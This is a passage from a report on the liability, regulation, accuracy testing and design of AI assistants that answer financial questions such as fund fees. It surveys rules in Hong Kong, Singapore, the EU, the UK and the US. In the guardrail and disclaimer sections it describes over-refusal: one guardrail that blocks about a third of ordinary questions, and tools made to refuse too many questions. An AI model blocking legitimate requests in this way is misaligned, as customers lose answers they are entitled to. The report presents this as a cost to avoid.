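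In July a Delaware judge issued an early ruling in activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the ruling relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions about AI for later. None of these courts has decided whether someone who lost money by acting on a false AI answer can recover it.

### Terms that limit liability

A firm could go further than a warning and have customers agree not to hold it liable. For US investment advisers, such an agreement, known as a hedge clause, can itself break the law. According to Katten's *Are Hedge Clauses Valid?* (2025), the SEC's first statement on hedge clauses concerned wording that "no assurance can be given as to its accuracy" for information about particular securities. Many chatbots have a similar disclaimer in their footer.

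The SEC applied its current policy in January in *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026). The two advisers' contracts limited their liability mainly to gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. One clause said that clients kept their rights under securities law, but the SEC still found the terms misleading. It considers "few (if any)" such limits on liability acceptable in contracts with retail clients.

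The advisers settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $150,000 in total, which also covered other violations (Akin's *Hedge Clauses in Focus*). McDermott's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement* notes that the SEC didn't contend that any client had been misled. An adviser whose terms say "you use our AI assistant at your own risk" could therefore violate section 206(2) even if every answer is correct. Limiting what the assistant does would be safer. According to Katten, there is now little question that advisers can limit the types of services they provide, so an adviser can offer an assistant that explains account forms and doesn't discuss funds.

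### Recovering the money from the supplier

A broker that compensates 200 customers for losses of $900 each pays $180,000. Whether it can recover any of that depends mostly on its contract with the company that supplied the assistant. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a broker that pays $24,000 a year could recover at most that amount, and only if the supplier broke a promise. The supplier's standard terms may not promise accuracy. Under OpenAI's terms, as AEI quotes them, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy".

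A broker with bargaining power could ask for a more specific promise, such as one that the assistant will quote fees only from the broker's database, with compensation if it doesn't. Even then, the broker can't blame the supplier for an outdated prospectus that the broker's own staff uploaded. The supplier may also have built the assistant on a model from another developer, with which the broker has no contract.

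Product liability is poorly suited to compensating a customer who was given a wrong fee, even though it doesn't require proof of fault. In the UK, it generally covers AI only inside a physical product, which excludes most standalone software, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. A new EU directive that applies from December 2026 treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss like an overpaid fee. Product liability law in most US states has a similar limit.

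The broker might instead argue that the supplier acted as its agent and owed it a duty of care. The AI model can't be liable as an agent because it isn't a legal person, but the supplier could be. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant argue that a software company was the agent of employers that had allegedly delegated screening to it. That ruling concerned discrimination law, and many supply contracts state that neither party is the other's agent, so this argument is probably weak.

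Under English law, a firm that has to compensate a customer may also be able to claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The firm would have to show that the developer was also liable to the customer for the same loss. That is difficult with a general-purpose model, because the taskforce concluded that its developer will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. A developer can foresee that its model will make errors, but it is less clear that it should have foreseen this broker using the model to quote this fund's fee without a database.

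Insurance may not compensate the customer either. Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025) reports that professional indemnity policies, which normally cover negligent advice, typically won't pay if an AI system gave the misinformation directly to the customer. The same policy might pay if an employee repeated the AI system's answer to the customer over the phone.

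## Testing and monitoring for accuracy

Negligence law, FINRA's supervision rule and the UK's Consumer Duty all depend partly on whether a firm took reasonable steps, but none specifies how many of an AI assistant's answers to check or how many errors are too many. Regulators in Asia and the EU have written more directly about AI accuracy, and US banks have tested other kinds of models under official guidance for well over a decade.

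### What regulators ask for

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Standard for accuracy | Covers a fund-fee assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong circular (2024) | In force | "commensurate with the specific use case" | Yes, at a licensed firm |
| Singapore guidelines (2026) | Apply in stages from October 2027 | Controls in proportion to risk | Yes |
| ESMA statement (2024) | Guidance on existing EU law | Checks on the information that AI tools use and give | Yes, at an investment firm with retail clients |
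| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to credit scoring from December 2027 | An "appropriate level of accuracy" | No |
| US model risk guidance (2026) | Current, but not enforceable | The bank's own thresholds | No, because it excludes generative AI |
| OCC examiner framework (2026) | Current, but not binding on banks | Controls matched to the consequences of failure | Yes, at a national bank |

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses brokers, advisers and fund managers, deals most fully with false statements. Its circular on language models took effect in November 2024. According to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), firms must test the whole system, from the user's question to the final answer, including any component that retrieves documents. They must validate it again after a material change and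 document the results. They must also assess a product's reliability even if the supplier markets it as free of hallucination.

The SFC generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses. For these, a person must check the model's output for factual accuracy before the client receives it. The firm must also test whether the tool answers consistently when a question is reworded, and warn clients, each time they use the tool, that it may be wrong. An assistant that recommends a fund because of its fee is a high-risk use, while one that only states the fee may not be.

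Read literally, the requirement for human review bars chatbots from giving live investment advice. The SFC sounded more flexible in November 2026, when it published a survey of 20 large institutions. It said controls should match an application's authority and potential impact, which didn't mean a person had to approve every output, according to 智通财经's *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及 负责任的规模化发展仍具挑战* (2026). The SFC was describing its approach to AI in general, so firms would be unwise to assume the remark repeals the circular's stricter rule for advice. The regulator also plans new guidance on AI agents, according to Srinivasan's *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (2026). In the survey, 30% of the institutions already used agents in their operations and another 25% were piloting them.

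The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its AI guidelines on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that a firm is accountable for AI in its services even if another company built or runs it. The oversight requirements start in October 2027 and the controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS's 2025 draft put testing and monitoring among the life cycle controls, so firms have almost two years before the part most relevant to factual errors applies. They can already use a handbook on generative AI guardrails that Singapore's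 banking association published in March 2026, described in Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms that MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, applies when they use AI to serve retail clients. ESMA (2024) asked firms to control the accuracy of the information that AI tools use in investment advice, with checks both before and after information reaches clients. ESMA called the statement initial guidance and does not appear to have replaced it.

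Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Providers must declare how accurate these systems are and which measures they used. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. For a credit score, accuracy mostly means good prediction. If a model gives 100 borrowers a 5% chance of default each and about five default, its predictions were good. The system can still make factual errors, such as misreading a monthly income of €4,000 as €40,000.

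### Model risk management at US banks

Model risk management is the practice of validating, documenting and monitoring models whose errors could cause loss. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described good practice in a document known as SR 11-7. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of its car loans will default next year. Validating it involves three tasks:

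- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions. They might object that all the data came from years of low unemployment.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare predictions with results. If 3% of the loans defaulted, the model needs attention.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they keep checking whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

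SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and puts less emphasis on organisational structure. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes this as a more flexible approach to independence. Hong Kong's SFC, by contrast, wants different people to develop and validate a model where practicable.

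The new US guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software. It therefore covers neither part of a fee assistant that combines a language model with a database lookup. Banks won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following the guidance, but they can still face action for unsafe practices or for breaking the law.

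*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, complains that bankers must resolve many of their AI concerns themselves. The regulators promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November the OCC also gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can make payments might need stricter controls than an advanced model that drafts internal memos.

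Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework creates no expectations for banks. Much of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks will still need answers for examiners, because the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, according to a Reuters report that Tolomia (2026) cites. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers.

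The older method suits a fee assistant well despite the exclusion, because a bank can check a quoted fee against the prospectus the same day, whereas it must wait a year to learn whether a default prediction was right.

### Defining an error and building a test

A firm has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure its error rate. For the fee assistant, it might require each answer to give the total annual charge, correct on that day, for the share class the customer can buy. It also needs rules for omissions, such as a missing exit charge, and a separate count of refusals. Two people should mark some of the same answers independently, because a measured error rate of 1% is unreliable if they disagree about 10% of the answers.

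The test questions should resemble those that customers ask, so past calls and emails are a good source. Staff can take the correct answers from the original documents. A random sample of customer questions gives an estimate of the overall error rate. To look for weaknesses, the firm should add harder cases, such as a fee that changed last week, two share classes with similar names, or a customer who assumes the wrong fee and writes "since the fee is only 0.05%, how much will I pay?" It should report the results for these cases separately, because including them would overstate the error rate in normal use.

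The people who adjust the assistant shouldn't see all the test questions, or they may fix those answers without improving the rest. Asking each question several times, as Saturn did, is useful, but 60 questions asked five times each provide less evidence than 300 different questions, because an assistant that has the wrong document for a fund will probably get a question about that fund wrong all five times.

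### How many answers to check

If an assistant gets a share *p* of its answers wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent, randomly chosen answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 answers, this 95% upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%. The true error rate could be far lower, even zero, but the assistant could also be getting 10,000 of every million answers wrong.

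| Answers checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong answers still possible per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If the firm finds one error in 300 answers, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

The threshold should depend on the harm an error could do. A firm might accept a 1% rate of trivial rounding errors but only a 0.1% rate of materially wrong fees, so it would need about 3,000 error-free answers on fees before launch. For serious pension tax errors, it might accept no more than one in 10,000 answers, which would require about 30,000 error-free answers. If staff take two minutes to check each one, that would take 1,000 hours, and passing those questions to a human adviser might be cheaper. Fees are much easier to check because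 software can compare every answer with a database.

A sample of all conversations gives little information about rare topics. If 5% of customers ask about pension withdrawals, 300 random chats will include about 15 on that topic. Even if all 15 answers are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for pension withdrawals is 18%. The firm should therefore take a separate sample for each topic on which an error could be expensive. According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring under the OCC framework may similarly cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance.

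Requiring a sample with no errors is also an unreliable test. If a firm allowed no errors in 300 answers, an assistant with a 0.2% error rate would fail about 45% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate would pass about 5% of the time. If the firm made ten trivial changes to the second assistant and retested it with new questions after each, the assistant would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Firms should therefore record the failed tests as well as the one they passed.

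### How well people catch AI errors

Human review reduces errors but doesn't remove them. If 4% of an assistant's drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 75% of those, 1% of the answers that customers receive are still wrong:

4% × (1 − 0.75) = 1%

With 100,000 drafts a month, reviewers would stop 3,000 wrong answers and let 1,000 through. A second reviewer who also caught 75% of wrong answers would reduce the final error rate to 0.25%, but only if the two reviewers missed errors independently. In practice, both may miss a wrong fee that looks plausible.

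The 75% figure is only an illustration, and people can do much worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

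*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment closer to financial work, in which management consultants worked on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of those without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The consultants had spreadsheet data and interview notes that could have exposed GPT-4's mistake.

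Both experiments involved judgment, whereas a reviewer can check a fund's fee in the prospectus. Fee errors should therefore be easier to catch, provided the reviewer does check. A reviewer who only reads the draft is unlikely to notice the false 0.05%, because many index funds do charge about that much. The firm can help by showing the source passage beside each figure and giving reviewers enough time to read it.

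Better models can also make reviewers less alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI drafts behave in the same way, some of the benefit of a better model will be lost. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong drafts from 4% to 1%, but reviewers who used to catch three quarters of the errors now catch only half. The share of wrong answers that reach customers then falls from 1% to 0.5%. It would have fallen to 0.25% if reviewers had still caught three quarters.

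A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some among the drafts. This also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers attentive. The test needs to be fairly large to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 59% to 87%. If 4% of drafts are wrong, between 0.5% and 1.6% of answers would then reach customers with an error. The firm must remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before the answers go out.

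### After launch

Customers will ask questions that the test didn't include, so the firm has to keep sampling live answers. Small, frequent samples reveal problems earlier than large, occasional ones. Checking 75 answers a week takes about as much work as checking 300 every four weeks. If a fault pushes the error rate to 1%, the first weekly sample has a 53% chance of including an error, and the firm could stop the assistant three weeks earlier. Staff should also read the conversations that led to complaints, but they should keep these out of the random sample because customers complain about the worst answers.

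To trace an error, staff need the logs that FINRA suggests and a record of the documents behind each answer.

A supplier's update can change the answers even if the firm changes nothing. The SFC and the OCC both describe new checks after material changes. The simplest check is to ask the old and new versions the same questions and read every answer that differs. Suppose each version gets 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, but only two of those questions are the same. The error rate hasn't changed, but the new version gets eight questions wrong that the old one answered correctly.

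Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while, giving them time for this comparison. If a supplier doesn't, the firm can ask the model the same short set of questions every morning and investigate any unexpected change in its answers. When a supplier shares little information, the SFC asks firms to assess the supplier's risk management as far as practicable and to check that the model's answers suit the firm's particular use.

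A firm that finds an error should look for others. If three answers in a random sample of 300 are wrong, the best estimate is that about 1,000 of the month's 100,000 answers are wrong, and the firm has identified only three. Suppose the cause is an old prospectus that someone uploaded on March 3. The firm should replace it, then search the logs for every answer since that date that used it. If 600 customers received the wrong fee and 200 of them bought the fund, the firm should contact those 200 first, giving them the correct fee and explaining how to claim any loss. It should also send the other 400 a correction, because they may still be deciding whether to buy.

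The firm should also add the question to its permanent test set, so that a later update doesn't bring the error back unnoticed.

### Should regulators set a maximum error rate?

No financial regulator in Hong Kong, Singapore, the EU, the UK or the US appears to have set a maximum error rate for a language model's answers. The SFC and the AI Act use the words "commensurate" and "appropriate", and US model risk guidance refers to a bank's own performance thresholds. FINRA's testing suggestions, the FCA's October 2026 examples and the US rule on automated home valuations also set no number.

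A numerical standard would give small firms a definite target and make it harder for a firm to choose a lenient standard after seeing its own results. Financial regulators already use numerical thresholds for some errors. In Luxembourg, where many European funds are based, the regulator treats a mistake in an equity fund's share price as significant if it exceeds 1%, and investors who lost money as a result are due compensation. But that threshold measures the size of an error, not how often errors occur. It also works because the regulator and the fund can agree on what the correct price was.

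AI answers have no comparable standard measure. A firm could meet a 1% limit on errors by attracting easy questions, having its assistant refuse difficult ones or counting omissions as correct. A single limit would also treat a rounding error and a £17,500 pension tax charge alike, unless regulators set separate limits for each kind of mistake. Small firms would struggle to prove that they complied. If an adviser's assistant answered 500 questions a year and the adviser checked every answer and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would still be about 0.6%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take a much larger test.

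Customers might also lose some protection if regulators set an acceptable error rate. If the rate were one wrong fee per 1,000 conversations, a bank with a million conversations a year could argue that misleading 1,000 customers was within the rules. The bans on misleading statements contain no such allowance, and a firm that can look up the correct fee in its own database has little need for one.

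A general maximum error rate therefore seems a bad idea, but regulators could standardise the evidence by asking each firm to set its thresholds before testing and to record how it defined an error, how many answers it checked and how many were wrong. An examiner could then tell whether a broker that reported no errors had checked 50 answers or 30,000. Regulators could also publish a recommended sample size for common questions about fees and account charges, where the correct answer is rarely in dispute.

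## Whether regulation changes how models are built

A ban on false statements could lead a developer to train its model differently, or lead a broker to connect the model to better documents and software or have its staff check more answers. To prevent the false 0.05% fee, for example, the developer could train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the fee, the broker could connect it to a fee database, and a compliance officer could compare 300 answers a month with the prospectuses.

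Regulation most clearly affects the work of compliance staff. Randall reports that in a 2026 survey of US investment advisers' compliance testing, about 72% of firms said they had increased their testing around AI, the largest rise for any topic. Firms employ compliance staff largely because of regulation, so customer demand probably explains little of the increase. Part of it may reflect wider use of AI.

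It is harder to show that regulation changed a product or a model. An accurate assistant is weak evidence of this, because customers also want to know the right fee. Better evidence would be a feature that the law requires but few customers would ask for, or a document in which the builder names the rule it was trying to satisfy.

### Product features that reduce errors

Grounding a model in source documents can make a large difference to its accuracy. *FinanceBench* (Islam et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 150 questions about listed companies and varied what it could read.

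| What the model could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 9% |
| Passages that a search tool picked from many companies' filings | 19% |
| Passages that a search tool picked from the right filing | 50% |
| The whole of the right filing | 79% |
| The exact passage with the answer | 85% |

Newer models would score higher, but the comparison shows that scores depend heavily on finding the right document. A broker whose assistant searches 2,000 prospectuses at once may gain much less accuracy than one whose software first identifies the customer's fund and share class.

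Calculators can reduce the arithmetic errors a model makes even when it has the right document. In *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (2022), Gao and colleagues replaced the numbers in school maths problems with much larger ones. Accuracy fell from 66% to 23% when the model did the arithmetic itself, but only from 72% to 61% when it wrote a short program and a computer ran it. A fee assistant can work the same way. The model picks out the $100,000 investment and the 0.50% fee, and ordinary software multiplies them. The result will still be wrong if the model gives the software 0.05%.

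Citations let a customer or employee check an answer if the source supports it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that citations fully supported only about 52% of sentences from four AI search tools. A firm can reduce this problem by having software confirm that a quoted fee appears in the cited passage, but that check would not catch a fee for the wrong share class.

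A product can also refuse to answer when it finds no evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fee questions concern funds whose prospectuses are missing, and the model would guess 20 of those fees correctly. Blocking all 50 answers prevents 30 errors but also withholds 20 correct answers. The assistant could send those customers to an employee or link to the fund manager's website.

Approved templates go further by limiting what the model can write. Bank of America built Erica, the assistant it launched in 2018, to choose among prepared responses instead of composing new ones. Such an assistant can't invent a fee, though it can still choose the wrong response.

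### Why firms chose these designs

Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, handled about 245 million interactions in 2024. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that a Google model identified the customer's request, while the bank's own systems looked up account information and did calculations. This should prevent many factual errors, but the bank emphasised that the design kept customers' data away from the outside model. Privacy rules may therefore have shaped the product more than any rule on accuracy.

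Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant that draws on about 100,000 internal documents. According to OpenAI's case study, advisers graded its answers and the bank ran daily tests to catch new errors. The case study gives adoption figures but no error rate. The bank had legal reasons to put an adviser between the model and the client, but advisers would want an accurate assistant anyway, because the alternative was to search the documents by hand.

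In 2025, the payments company Klarna, which has a Swedish banking licence, began recruiting people for customer service again for commercial reasons, after its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. A bank can have its software hand customers over to staff because the law requires it to investigate disputed payments, or because customers dislike arguing with software.

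The table separates features that most customers would want from those that are easier to attribute to regulation.

| Feature | Would most customers want it anyway? | Related US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the current fee | Yes | Bans on false statements |
| Passing a disputed payment to staff | Yes | Regulation E |
| A template that a principal has approved | Probably not | FINRA Rule 2210 |
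| Chat records kept for three years | Few would ask | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
| Declining to say which fund to buy | No, many want an answer | Rules on advice and recommendations |

The last three features are better evidence of regulatory influence. But they mainly concern approval, records and permission to give advice, so a broker could have all three and still quote the wrong fee.

In July 2024, OpenAI introduced tools for exporting and auditing ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, and said they could help customers comply with several sets of rules, including FINRA's. The tools help a broker trace an error afterwards, but they don't make the model less likely to produce one.

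### Bloomberg's finance-specific safeguards

Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms, has published unusually detailed research on designing AI safeguards around financial rules. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 categories of risky content, including market abuse and disclosure of confidential information. Another category, "financial services impartiality", covers price forecasts, rankings of investments and answers about whether to buy, sell or hold. Many customers would welcome such answers, so regulation explains this category better than customer demand does.

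The researchers then tested four guardrails, separate programs that flag risky questions or answers. The test material included 10,400 questions and 7,340 answers from four exercises in which trained participants tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. People labelled each question and answer as safe or unsafe.

With its standard instructions, the best guardrail caught only 22% of unsafe questions and 12% of unsafe answers. Adding Bloomberg's categories to the instructions helped one guardrail, ShieldGemma, catch 35% of the unsafe questions and 25% of the unsafe answers, but it then flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions. If a firm received 100,000 questions a month and 100 were unsafe, a guardrail with those rates would catch 35 of the unsafe questions and block almost 33,000 legitimate ones.

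Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the new instructions had little effect because developers had trained the guardrails to recognise other categories. If so, firms that want a guardrail to recognise prohibited financial advice may need to train one on financial examples. Financial rules could plausibly affect model training this way, though the model affected would be the small one that filters answers rather than the large one that writes them.

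The study is much less informative about factual errors. The researchers focused on harmful content and treated reliability as a separate question of quality. A guardrail given only the sentence "This fund charges 0.05% a year" can't detect that the figure is wrong. The paper also doesn't show how many of Bloomberg's products use the 14 categories.

### Developers' policies and evaluations

Developers' policies borrow some concepts from financial regulation. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said in May 2024 that the assistant should inform users about financial matters without giving "regulated advice". In 2023, OpenAI's usage policy restricted tailored financial advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. The October 2025 version applied a similar restriction to tailored advice "that requires a license", giving law and medicine as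 examples.

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review certain consumer-facing uses of Claude in finance, including investment advice, and required disclosure that AI was involved. Deployers had to meet these requirements, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic trained Claude differently.

Developers train models to make fewer factual errors, but usually present this as a general improvement. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a public report on the model's safety and performance, describes reducing hallucinations as a focus of training. The share of claims with factual errors was 65% lower for the reasoning version than for the earlier model o3. The card doesn't attribute this work to a financial regulator, and users in every industry benefit from it.

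AI companies also seem to run finance evaluations mainly for commercial reasons. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 55.3% on Finance Agent, a Vals AI test that includes research in SEC filings but doesn't measure compliance with SEC rules. OpenAI's personal finance benchmark is closer to the questions consumers ask, but OpenAI had a personal finance feature to sell.

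Regulation and demand are harder to separate when the customer is a bank. A bank may prefer a more accurate model partly because it could have to compensate its own customers for errors. If developers compete for the bank's business, its legal duties can affect how they train models, even though no system card mentions those duties. This effect is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't show its size.

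Developers don't appear to have made their chatbots more cautious about personalised financial advice. After the October 2025 policy change led to reports that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and medical advice, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health research, said the model's behaviour had not changed. Seven months later, OpenAI let users link their financial accounts to ChatGPT.

The best evidence on disclaimers comes from medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that about 26% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, compared with 1% in 2025. No comparable study of financial questions appears to exist. If the trend in finance was similar, models became less likely to qualify their answers while regulators were taking more interest in the models.

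### AI Live Testing

The FCA can influence design more directly. In April 2025 it proposed AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms test AI applications with the regulator's support. The FCA said this would include validating models by their outputs. This approach suits a fee assistant because staff can check its answers against the prospectus without understanding how the model produced them.

Participating firms receive regulatory support from the FCA and technical support from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. The FCA may also give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement for it. It runs a separate scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, for firms at an earlier stage of experimenting with AI.

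The FCA (2026) lists the participants in both groups:

- **First group:** Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl.
- **Second group:** Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows and UBS.

The second group began testing in April 2026. Its projects include targeted investment support, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents and checks for money laundering. Testing the first two could reveal the kinds of factual errors that mislead customers. Some applicants to the scheme used small language models or neurosymbolic AI, which combines learned models with explicit rules. Such a rule could, for example, stop a model from inventing a pension allowance. But the applicants had already chosen these designs when they applied, so the scheme didn't lead to them.

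None of the participants is a leading developer of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The scheme is therefore more likely to change how a bank configures a model than how a developer trains it.

The FCA has reported little about the scheme's results so far. It drew partly on the scheme for its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice, and it plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. No public document appears to show that a participant changed a product because of the tests. If the evaluation describes such changes, the FCA will need to consider whether these firms, which volunteered, would have made them anyway.

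The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) shows why firms wanted help. It covers 67 responses, only 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or whether a model needed 95%, and whether it had to perform as well as a person or much better. The FCA reported these questions without answering them.

Some respondents also asked the FCA to develop standard performance benchmarks for AI in finance. These might influence developers more than testing one bank's assistant at a time. Kalai and colleagues recommend benchmarks that penalise wrong answers. If banks bought models partly based on their scores on such a benchmark, developers would have a reason to train models to answer "I don't know" rather than give a fee that may be wrong.

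The FCA is also starting to address technology companies directly. Its November 2026 expectations on AI agents were addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA plans to work with leading AI developers on a framework for agents, according to EconoTimes. The framework is meant to cover agents' identity, their authority to act for customers, accountability and how they carry out instructions. It could affect how developers build agents, but it might not reduce errors in ordinary chat answers.

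### Questionnaires and contracts

Most financial firms can't retrain the models they use, which is the main objection to the idea that the firms' regulatory duties will improve those models. A small broker that pays for access to a model can't change its training data, but it can ask the supplier questions and buy from a competitor if the answers are poor.

The AI supplier DeepVest based its nine questions for advisers to ask about AI tools on the SEC's 2027 examination priorities and a US Treasury risk framework. Randall reports that they include whether the tool separates facts from inferences and guesses, whether it answers the same question consistently, whether its supplier discloses an error rate, and whether the adviser can export a complete record of the tool's activity.

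Small customers can have some influence together. Suppose a supplier has 500 advisory firms as customers, each paying $10,000 a year, and a tenth would leave if they couldn't export their records. The supplier could lose $500,000 a year, so spending $200,000 to add the feature would be worthwhile. The developer of the underlying model may have millions of other users and much less reason to respond to those 50 firms.

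The questionnaires won't change much if suppliers don't answer them. Respondents to the FCA said some suppliers could not or would not disclose margins of error or known biases in their training data. They also said suppliers continuously update large models without telling users what changed. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* reports that the FCA called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk frameworks.

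Even an honest answer may not help, because the error rate can be low overall but much higher for questions about share classes. The broker needs the error rate for its own uses, or the right to run enough tests to measure it.

Contracts can make these requests enforceable. A broker could require advance notice of model changes, time to test a new version and the right to return to the old one. A promise to quote fees only from the broker's database would affect the product's design more directly than a general promise of "high accuracy".

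The EU has used legislation to strengthen firms' position with their technology suppliers. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts with these suppliers to include certain terms, such as audit rights for important services. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations. Both laws impose duties on suppliers that a small broker would struggle to negotiate, but neither requires a developer to report how often its model misquotes a fund fee.

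Respondents to the FCA said some firms avoid the problem by using only models they built themselves. This gives the firms more information and control, but a bank's own model might still make more mistakes than a leading developer's.

### Disclaimers and refusals

Liability can also encourage cheap changes that don't reduce the error rate. Adding "AI can make mistakes" below a chat window costs almost nothing, while connecting an assistant to current fee data for every fund takes money and maintenance. A developer that faces no financial licensing rules may see little reason to do more than add the warning.

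Gehrmann and colleagues note that a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons accepts specialised advice, including financial advice, if the model adds a disclaimer, but that this may not satisfy the rules for brokers, advisers and the companies that build products for them. In October, the FCA also asked general-purpose AI providers for disclaimers, not for a minimum standard of accuracy. Licensed firms have more reason to make the answers accurate, because a disclaimer is a weak defence when they tell a customer the wrong fee.

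Firms may also respond to liability by making their tools refuse too many questions or by not launching useful tools. Some respondents told the FCA that senior managers hesitated to approve AI because they did not know what "reasonable steps" required and feared personal consequences. One firm said people expected an AI tool to be perfect or nearly perfect, even when it did better than a person could.

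A customer who gets a wrong answer has a record to complain about, but one who gets no answer may give up. The UK's Consumer Duty gives firms some reason to avoid both outcomes, since it requires them to support customers' understanding. US bans on false statements put much less pressure on firms to answer.

Regulators could reduce this bias by asking firms to report refusals as well as errors. Suppose one assistant answers 990 of 1,000 ordinary fee questions and gets five wrong, while another answers 600 and gets one wrong. An examiner who counted only errors would prefer the second assistant, even though it left 400 questions unanswered.
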